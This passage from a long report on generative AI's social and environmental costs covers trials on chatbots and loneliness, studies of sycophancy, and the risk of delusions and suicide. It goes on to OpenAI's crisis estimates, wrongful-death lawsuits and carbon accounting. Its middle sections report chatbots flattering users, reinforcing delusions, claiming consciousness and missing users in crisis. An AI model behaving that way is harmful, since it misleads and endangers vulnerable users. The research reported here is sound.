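Comparing the two groups is less informative. Both came from the same pool and answered the same questions a month apart, which helps account for the effects of filling in the questionnaire twice. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and those willing to talk to an AI every weekday may differ from those who signed up for one conversation. The month-long group also had a daily routine of conversations and questions. Separating the effect of the AI from that of the routine would have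 required a group with some other daily task.

Participants who debated British politics with the model for a month ended with better emotional health than the single-conversation group, while those who discussed personal matters did not. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time people could have spent on something more useful. But arguing about policy with a chatbot seems unlikely to improve mental health, so part of the gain may have come from the routine or from who took part. The direct comparison between topics is more reliable because topics were randomly assigned. In that comparison, emotional health was 0.06 SD worse among people who had emotional conversations, a very small difference.

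### Flattering advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or had no AI. Those with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but spent just as much time with other people.

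In a separate experiment with 592 people, participants who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. These effects are small. The three-week study deliberately used dilemmas in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so that flattery would make a difference. The satisfaction result also compares two kinds of AI, so it cannot show whether AI use in general makes people less satisfied with their friends.

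Part of this harm may be an internality, meaning that users bring it on themselves without foreseeing it. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 55% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Kirk's trial also suggests that first impressions are a poor guide, because the appeal of a warm model fades. But neither result shows that users fail to foresee a loss. To test this, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how they expected to feel after a month and compare the answers with how they then felt.

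### Chatbots compared with people, journals and games

Trials can better show whether chatbots help when some participants do something other than talk to an AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small one.

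Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their social lives more, which Guingrich and Graziano consider a possible cause for concern. However, the measure counts both helpful and harmful effects, so a high score could mean that the chatbot had improved someone's friendships. How humanlike Replika seemed to each participant was also not randomly assigned, so the relationship may not be causal.

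UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial of 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, each student texted another first-year student chosen at random, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media.

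The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the participants in the human group exchanged contact details.

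The comparison was somewhat unfair to the chatbot. The human partners had met briefly in person before they began texting, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, adds that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and a campus offers plenty of people to talk to. For someone with nobody to text, using a chatbot should be compared with being alone. UBC Psychology's researchers say that the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful, and that more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, might benefit from them.

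#### Evidence of benefits

Chatbots do seem to help for a short time. The Canadian students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found relief from loneliness both in an experiment and in users' reviews of companion apps. According to the review of AI companions, such apps relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief persisted in studies lasting about a week. These findings are compatible with the Canadian one, since a chatbot can improve someone's mood after each conversation without making them less lonely two weeks later.

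*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports longer-lasting gains from Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. For six weeks, 486 students at three American colleges either had the app or were on a waiting list for it. By the end, those with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, a difference of 0.33 SD. Their loneliness also fell slightly faster and their sense of belonging grew slightly more. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

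Six of about a dozen outcomes improved significantly. That is more than chance would probably produce, but the outcomes overlap and none of the six results was strong on its own. Students on the waiting list knew they were missing something, which may have affected their answers. Two authors work for the company that makes the app, and another advises it and owns shares. The trial also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the rest of the app, which recommends activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. If those activities produced the benefit, the app helped by encouraging students to interact with other people.

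Flourish is a preventive tool for students in general, so the trial does not show whether AI can treat mental illness. Kirk and colleagues also caution that their results apply to general-purpose AI, not to systems trained for therapy.

### Taking AI away from regular users

Most of these trials gave people a chatbot for a few minutes a day and asked them to talk about themselves, which is not how most people use AI. Zhao and colleagues instead blocked access to AI for 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of whom used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in the treatment group and one day in the control group.

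Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the control group (p = 0.028). A change of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also reported seeing people in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and working no less. Its members' emotional state and wider wellbeing did not change significantly.

One explanation is that people ask a chatbot things they would otherwise have asked someone else, such as a relative who knows a recipe or a colleague who could discuss an idea. About 8% of the two-week group's written comments described turning to people for such things, 19% described seeking more interaction in general, and 42% reported little or no change in participants' social lives.

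The trial by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence that everyday use of AI can make people lonelier, but it is not conclusive. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable without it. The trial was designed to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, so an estimate of 0.10 needs confirmation. More people dropped out of the control group (26%, compared with 14%), probably because that group stood to earn a bonus of less than $6 instead of $80. Adjusting for the difference in dropout gave similar results.

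Among the 442 people who responded to a follow-up two weeks later, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group and reported using AI much less. But ChatGPT's records, which 326 people shared, showed no significant difference in use. Either there were too few records to reveal a real difference, or people overestimated how much their use had changed. If they did, they might also have overestimated the change in their loneliness.

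The trial also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week. In the survey of what chatbots are worth to their users, 12% refused even $500 to go a month without AI. Such people would not have joined the trial, and they may be the ones who gain most from AI, socially or otherwise.

### Displacement and its effects on other people

Social displacement occurs when a technology takes up time or attention that would otherwise have gone to other people. It is the main way one person's chatbot use could affect the wellbeing of people who don't use the chatbot, and so the main reason to look for an externality in this area.

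Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for displacement over a longer period. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two gives the link between chatbot use and wellbeing that runs through human contact:

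−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one SD above average would therefore have wellbeing about 0.02 SD lower by this route, far too little to notice. Use at the first survey had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later.

Zhang and colleagues' coefficients don't support their conclusion that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between sustained use and lower wellbeing. After they adjusted for contact, an association of −0.05 to −0.06 remained. It was not statistically significant, but it was more than twice as large as the part explained by contact.

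The order of events is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at the second survey. Someone who moved to a new city during the year might see fewer people and use chatbots more as a result. And 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Heavy users and happier people were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues adjusted only for the differences they had measured.

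Even a perfect version of this study would cover only the users. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends time with an AI companion instead of a friend, the friend also loses company and support. If enough people did this, communities could lose some of the trust and mutual help that depend on regular contact.

The Canadian trial gives a rough idea of how much one person's chatbot use could affect someone else. Both students in a pair were participants, and on average texting each other made them less lonely. If one had switched to a chatbot, the other would have lost a partner through no choice of their own. That student could have lost as much as the one who switched, unless they found someone else to text.

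The effect on other people could also be positive. A colleague who no longer has to answer routine questions gains time, and a partner may be relieved not to hear about the same problem every evening. A person who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot, as some of the Finnish interviewees did, may handle the real one better. Zhao and colleagues asked participants about seeing other people, but did not ask those other people whether they welcomed the extra contact.

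The effects of a person's AI use on other people's wellbeing are almost entirely unmeasured. A trial could recruit couples, housemates or groups of friends, withhold AI from one randomly chosen member of each, and survey the others. This would measure effects on people close to the user, but not effects across a community, where people may have fewer others to talk to because so many are using AI.

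### Children and teenagers

All the trials described above recruited adults or university students, so their results may not apply to children, who are still learning how to make friends and settle arguments. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites a survey in which about three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, under a broad definition that includes confiding in a general chatbot.

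Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 284 children aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each participant read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote as a friend would and told the pupil that it cared. In the other, it was kind but mentioned that AI does not experience feelings. The children rated the friend-like version as more humanlike and trustworthy, and felt closer to it (3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8). More children preferred the friend-like version than the other one, but parents were more likely than their children to prefer the other one.

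The children who preferred the friendly chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other version or liked both. This suggests that a friendly style appeals most to children who already have difficulties. The same kind of self-selection makes surveys of adult users hard to interpret. The children only read short transcripts and did not talk to a chatbot during the study, so the results do not show whether a friendly chatbot would harm or help them.

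## Suicidal crises, delusions and other rare severe harms

The average effects of chatbots on loneliness and attachment are small, but an average can hide severe harm to very few people. Families and doctors have described users who became suicidal or lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. If this happened to one user in 100,000, it would affect 10,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

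### Why trials cannot detect rare harms

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants. If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode in one user in 20,000 each month, a trial of that size would have about a 90% chance of including no cases. When researchers see no cases among n people, the highest risk still compatible with the result (at 95% confidence) is roughly 3 ÷ n. For 2,028 people, that is about one in 680, or 1.5 million people among a billion users.

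Detection is harder still if the event also happens without chatbots, as suicide attempts and psychosis do. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two small risks, p₁ and p₂, a trial needs approximately:

people per group = 7.8 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If chatbots doubled a monthly risk from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 (invented figures), a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the increase. It would also be unethical to assign someone in a suicidal crisis to a chatbot that might make the crisis worse.

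Researchers therefore rely on case reports, court filings, health records and company logs. Case reports and court filings can show in detail what happened to one person, but not how often such harm occurs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, and at least 14 deaths linked to the serious cases. These totals depend on who comes forward and which cases reach the press. They could be far too low, and could also include people who would have become ill anyway.

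### OpenAI's estimates

Company logs cover the most people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy), 0.15% show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

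Multiplying each share by the number of weekly users gives the number of people it represents. STAT's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) pairs the shares with about 800 million users. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion users by September 2026.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
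|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have not changed since 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a higher user count but no new shares. The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one kind of sign.

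OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. When a condition is rare, false positives can make up much of the flagged total. If 500 of a million users had symptoms, a system that detected 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else would flag 400 real cases and about 300 false ones. The estimated share would be 0.07% instead of the true 0.05%, even though the system missed 100 people with symptoms.

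### Subtracting the base rate

Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Some people would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week if chatbots did not exist, and that base rate has to come off first:

excess harm = (rate among users − rate the same people would have had without chatbots) × number of users

Suppose the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning is exactly right and ChatGPT has a billion users. If 0.14% of them would have been planning suicide anyway, ChatGPT has added 100,000 cases. If 0.16% would have been, it has prevented 100,000. Whether ChatGPT causes or prevents cases on balance can therefore depend on a difference of 0.02 percentage points in the base rate, and nobody knows the base rate anywhere near that precisely.

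National mental health surveys cannot supply a baseline for ChatGPT conversations. They usually ask about the past year rather than the past week, and they record what people tell an interviewer rather than what they type into a chatbot. ChatGPT's users may also differ from the general population, because people in distress, like lonely people, may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

The estimates are still useful for planning. They suggest that hundreds of thousands of people in serious distress use ChatGPT each week, so a small change in how it responds could matter a great deal.

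### How an agreeable chatbot could reinforce a delusion

The leading explanation of how chatbots could cause harm is sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that it combines with a user's existing vulnerability and the chatbot's tendency to invent facts. A person mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the person returns with a stronger version of the same idea. This can continue all night with a chatbot, whereas a friend would probably object or change the subject at some point.

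The process does not require the user to reason badly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone gives to a belief should change with each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that they have made a great scientific discovery, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. On that assumption, ten separate agreements should raise the user's confidence to about 91%, because each one doubles the odds, taking them from 1:99 to 1,024:99. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, the assumption is wrong. Its agreement is then no evidence, and the user's confidence should stay at 1%.

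*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* builds a much fuller model of this kind. Restricting the simulated chatbot to true statements made false beliefs less common but did not eliminate them. Even a truthful chatbot can mislead if it mentions only the facts that favour the user's idea. The model shows that sycophancy could be enough to produce a delusion, but it does not measure how often this happens in real people.

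Real conversations fit the explanation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,000 messages from 19 people. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for much of the text. Something had gone wrong for all 19 people, and without logs from similar people who stayed well, nobody can tell whether the sycophancy in these conversations was unusual.

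Tests with simulated users allow a fairer comparison between models. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, reported on more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of leading models. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2 to 36%. These percentages are not rates for ordinary use, because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases and other AI models graded the replies. The older models could be tested only through the developers' programming interfaces, and they may have behaved differently in the apps most people used.

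*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit in which people graded the conversations, had similar results. Its raters described GPT-4o claiming to be conscious and GPT-5 calming the user down, although one rater noted a GPT-5 reply that redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

There is therefore strong evidence that some models reinforced delusions, but much weaker evidence that this made real people ill, or more ill than they would have been, because the tests used simulated users.

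### What health records show

"AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the reported cases mostly involve delusions (fixed false beliefs) without the hallucinations or disordered thought common in psychotic illness, and that some clinicians prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

The largest clinical study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the records of patients with a psychotic disorder for AI-related words, then read the notes to judge what part AI had played. They identified 28 patients (0.013% of the 215,712) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis.

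Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. This difference may mean that people are particularly vulnerable early in an illness, but it could also arise because clinicians ask more about recent habits when a patient first becomes psychotic. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before.

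The 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues cannot be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's figures, although they write that it "converges" with them. Their figure, from Vanderbilt, is the share of psychiatric patients whose clinicians happened to record a problem over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures give the share of all ChatGPT users who show possible signs in one week. The Vanderbilt figure is probably too low even for its own patients, since clinicians did not routinely ask about AI.

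Of the study's 28 cases, 24 dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the concern about GPT-4o's sycophancy, but the months after the release make up 57% of the study period, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing.

A Danish team that included the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in a similar way. Notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbots, including 11 cases of delusions and six of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In another count, 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their illness or for company. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard argues that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

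The cause is hard to isolate in individual cases. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode to drugs, but the chatbot may still have worsened or prolonged it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

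### Wrongful-death lawsuits

Most public detail about deaths comes from legal complaints, which contain one side's allegations. The parents of teenager Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT became their son's confidant and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations but did not. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in these suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

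California's courts have since combined many of the cases into one San Francisco proceeding, under the Superior Court of California's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents plaintiffs, says the court found that the cases raise common questions of law and fact. That finding supports handling them together but does not decide who is right. By December 2026 the proceeding included 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, on the grounds that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

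Some lawsuits concern harm to people other than the user, which would make it an externality in the strict sense. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause one of the two cases over these deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He ruled that the case could run alongside a similar one in state court, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

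Two groups of plaintiffs blame OpenAI for mass shootings. After an attack at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the families of seven victims sued the company for failing to notify the police about the alleged attacker. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty people who were present filed further complaints in September. The other case concerns the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, Law360).

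Eight state attorneys general also announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October, accusing the company of a range of illegal activities, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

Verdicts would settle responsibility in particular cases, but they would not establish how often these harms occur. Lawyers choose cases with strong evidence, and people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis have no reason to sue.

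### When chatbots direct people to help

Developers train chatbots to suggest crisis lines and other human support. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians found the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company's automated test scored the updated model at 91% and the previous version of GPT-5 at 77%. Across the company's mental health tests, the clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77% of ratings.

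Transluce found that newer models from several developers connect users to human support more often than older ones, and almost never endorse or facilitate suicide. The newer models still sometimes help with creative writing when the details suggest it is about the user's own death. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The two findings may be compatible, since models can improve a great deal and still miss many cases.

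Safeguards outside the conversation can fail too. ChatGPT's parental controls are supposed to notify parents when a teenager may be in danger, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that they did not.

None of these tests followed users afterwards, so it is unknown whether people who are shown a helpline number call it, or whether calling helps. If chatbots do bring some people to treatment sooner, estimates of excess harm should subtract the harm this prevents.

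### Data that would allow an estimate

To estimate excess harm, researchers would need to count outcomes such as hospital admissions, suicide attempts and deaths in the same way for people who use chatbots heavily, lightly or not at all. They could do this by linking health registers to AI companies' usage records, with users' consent and strict privacy protection. The linked data would show how long each person had used a chatbot, which model they used and whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs, and for clinicians to ask routinely about AI use.

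Even with linked records, heavy use could be a result of a crisis rather than its cause. Companies could partly solve this problem when they release a safer model, by giving it to a randomly chosen group of users a few weeks early and comparing serious outcomes between those users and the rest. This would measure the harm the old model caused relative to the new one, but not relative to having no chatbot. Detecting the doubled risk in the invented example would take 470,000 people in total, less than 0.05% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Finding enough participants would therefore be easier than getting permission to link their conversations to their medical records.

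## Why the costs cannot yet be added into one total

Generative AI's effects are measured in grams of carbon dioxide, litres of water, dollars on a power bill, percentage points of employment growth, exam marks and hospital admissions. To combine them into one cost, an analyst would have to attribute each harm to AI, subtract what would have happened anyway, convert the rest into money and count it only once. Analysts can complete most of these steps for climate damage, but not for lost skill or loneliness.

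### Dividing a training run among its uses

A developer trains a model once and then runs it for millions of people. The full cost of one reply therefore includes a share of the training:

cost per query = cost of running it + (cost of training ÷ number of queries over the model's life)

Meta reported that training Llama 3.3 70B caused 11,390 tonnes of location-based emissions, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper that proposes accounting rules for companies that buy AI. The table divides this figure among three assumed numbers of queries and adds 0.083 g for running each query, the location-based emissions from the electricity used by Google's median prompt.

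| Queries over the model's life | Training, per query | Training and running, per query | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.14 g | 1.22 g | 93% |
| 100 billion | 0.11 g | 0.20 g | 58% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01 g | 0.09 g | 12% |

The training footprint per query falls tenfold from each row to the next because the same training run is divided among ten times as many queries. Meta cannot count the actual queries because anyone can download this model. Companies that run their models only on their own servers could count them, but *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* found that no developer of a leading model discloses the number. In its example of a company that spends $100,000 on such a model, training makes up between 32% and 56% of the footprint, depending on how much use the model is assumed to get over its lifetime.

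Analysts also disagree about what counts as training. At three developers, final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing, so including failed runs and experiments could multiply the training figures by more than four. Developers also use large models to generate training text for smaller ones, a practice called distillation. The white paper would count generating that text as part of training the small model, but would not count training the large one, much as accountants count reprocessing but not the original smelting for recycled aluminium.

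Training has to be counted because developers can move computing from one stage to another. A model that has had more training may need less computing for each answer. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) therefore argues that a cost per unit of use must include hardware, experiments and training as well as the request itself. But *Hugging Carbon* (2026) points out that developers have not disclosed the energy used to train many of the most influential models.

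The white paper's interim answer is to report training on a separate line. This also helps analysts avoid the common mistake of multiplying a per-query figure that includes training by a larger number of queries, which counts training runs that never happened.

### What would have happened otherwise

A data centre's emissions are attributable to AI only if they would not have occurred without it. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that cryptocurrency mines cause a quarter of the pollution damage from American data centres. If an AI company takes over a mine's grid connection, local emissions may hardly change. If the mine then reopens elsewhere, or if the AI company builds on a new site instead, AI has increased total emissions.

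The same uncertainty applies to the time people spend with chatbots. Trials have compared chatbots with word games, journals, human strangers and other chatbots. Each result therefore measures the effect against a different baseline, and the results can't be added together.

Comparison groups also become harder to find as AI spreads. If AI affects only the people who use it, and affects them all equally, then:

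measured gap = effect on a user × (share using AI in one group − share using it in the other)

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI lowers each user's exam mark by 10 points. If 80% of pupils use it at one school and none at another, the schools' average marks differ by 8 points. Once use at the second school reaches 70%, the averages differ by only 1 point, although the harm to each user is the same. Researchers who know the share of users at each school can recover the 10 points by dividing the gap in marks by the difference in shares, but this also magnifies the random error. They would need 64 times as many pupils to be as precise as when the second school had no users.

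In the countries that use AI most, the remaining non-users are likely to be unusual, and AI can affect them too. Most working-age people worldwide still do not use AI products, but many live in countries too different from these for a fair comparison.

Researchers can still create a comparison group by paying some users to stop. This measures the effect of giving up AI while most others keep using it. An applicant who stops using AI to polish cover letters may lose interviews to those who continue, but if every applicant stopped, nobody would be at that disadvantage. Multiplying the individual effect by a billion users would therefore not give AI's combined effect on them.

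### Putting a price on the damage

Climate damage is the easiest to convert into money:

damage ($) = electricity (kWh) × emissions (tonnes per kWh) × carbon price ($ per tonne)

A reply that uses 0.24 Wh causes 0.08 g of emissions at 341 g per kWh, which is close to the location-based average for Google's data centres. At $190 a tonne, those emissions do about 0.0016 cents of damage. An agent prompt that uses 150 Wh causes 51 g of emissions, or about one cent of damage. The table also includes a lower carbon price and the damage from power stations' air pollution, which is about 1.8 cents per kWh on Muller's figures.

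| Request | Climate damage at $50 a tonne | Climate damage at $190 a tonne | Air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply, 0.24 Wh | 0.0004 cents | 0.0016 cents | 0.0004 cents |
| Agent prompt, 150 Wh | 0.26 cents | 0.97 cents | 0.27 cents |

At the higher price, a billion short replies a day would cause about $6 million of climate damage a year. The roughly 60 million tonnes that AI-focused data centres emitted in 2025 would cause about $11 billion of damage.

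#### The dispute over the carbon price

The price in this calculation is the social cost of carbon, the present value of all future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US government under President Biden put it at $50 in 2021 and $190 in 2023. Using the lower value instead of the higher one cuts Muller's estimate of the damage from all American data centres from $24.6 billion a year to $9.9 billion.

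Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give future damage. $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but only $52 at 3%. Economists also disagree about how much warming will harm economies, and governments disagree about whether to count damage in other countries.

Pricing AI's future emissions requires a forecast of what AI will do to the economy. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. They estimate that, under weak climate policy, a tonne emitted in 2050 would cause $166 of damage without AI. The estimate falls to $126 if AI raises growth modestly, as earlier information technology did, mainly because they assume that AI helps societies adapt to a warmer climate. It rises to $425 if AI transforms the economy as the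 Industrial Revolution did.

#### Deaths, lost skill and loneliness

Regulators have an established, if contested, way to value deaths. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Muller uses about that value, which the US Environmental Protection Agency derived from surveys and from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs.

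Lost skill has no comparable price. The wage method assumes that workers know roughly what risk they are taking, but chatbot users may not foresee the loss, so their willingness to use a chatbot does not show how much they value the lost practice. Surveys would have the same problem, because people can misjudge how AI affects their learning, as the Middlebury students without access did.

Economists could instead use the link between test scores and later earnings. The data on that link come from people who worked without AI. The link could weaken if AI does the work, or strengthen if employers need people who can catch AI's errors.

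Loneliness is no easier to price. One method is to convert it into life satisfaction and put a monetary value on that. But in the trial that blocked AI for two weeks, loneliness fell slightly while wider wellbeing did not change significantly, so this method might value the change at zero even if participants cared about it.

The total also depends on which harms it includes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes misinformation, bias, leaks of personal data and catastrophic risk. To use invented figures, a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion would add an expected $10 billion a year, nearly as much as the climate damage from AI-focused data centres. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten.

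### Double counting and netting

Even costs already in dollars can overlap. Under the usual accounting rules, a data centre's operator reports emissions from the electricity it buys, and a business that uses the AI reports its share of those emissions as supplier emissions. Both reports can be correct, but adding them counts the same tonne twice. Health estimates carry a similar risk, since a person who visits hospital with asthma may later die of the same exposure. Muller counts only deaths, partly for this reason.

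Most of the increase in PJM's capacity charges is a transfer to plant owners, so it does not belong in the same sum as pollution damage. Lost wages and lost skill can also overlap, because the wages a junior worker loses by missing a job include the higher pay that the training would have brought.

The price of electricity may already include some of the damage. Where power stations pay a carbon tax or buy emission permits, the data centre covers part of the climate cost through its electricity bill. Muller's figures do not subtract these payments.

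Whether to subtract AI's benefits from its costs depends on what the total is for. An analyst judging whether society is better off with AI should count all costs and benefits, including the value users get from free chatbots. A pollution tax should be based only on the pollution, because users already weigh their own benefit when they decide whether to use AI. A single net figure would also hide who gains and who loses.

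### What companies disclose

Companies could improve these estimates most directly by publishing more data. Only three of 11 large technology companies report the total electricity use of their data centres, according to EHN's *Lack of big tech transparency hides reality of data center environmental costs*, a summary of de Vries-Gao's study. Two report the water they use directly, and only Meta reports the water used to generate its electricity. None reports the impact of AI separately. Google's figure for a Gemini prompt covers one product, so it does not show the impact of the company's AI as a whole.

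Some companies would struggle to separate AI's electricity use from that of other computing even if they wanted to. In a colocation data centre, customers install and run their own servers, so the building's operator can meter the power but may not know what the servers are doing. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* therefore proposes a disclosure table in which AI providers would report each model's electricity use per token, the emissions of the grids that supply it, data-centre overhead, and emissions from training and hardware.

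### What the law requires

#### Data-centre rules in the European Union

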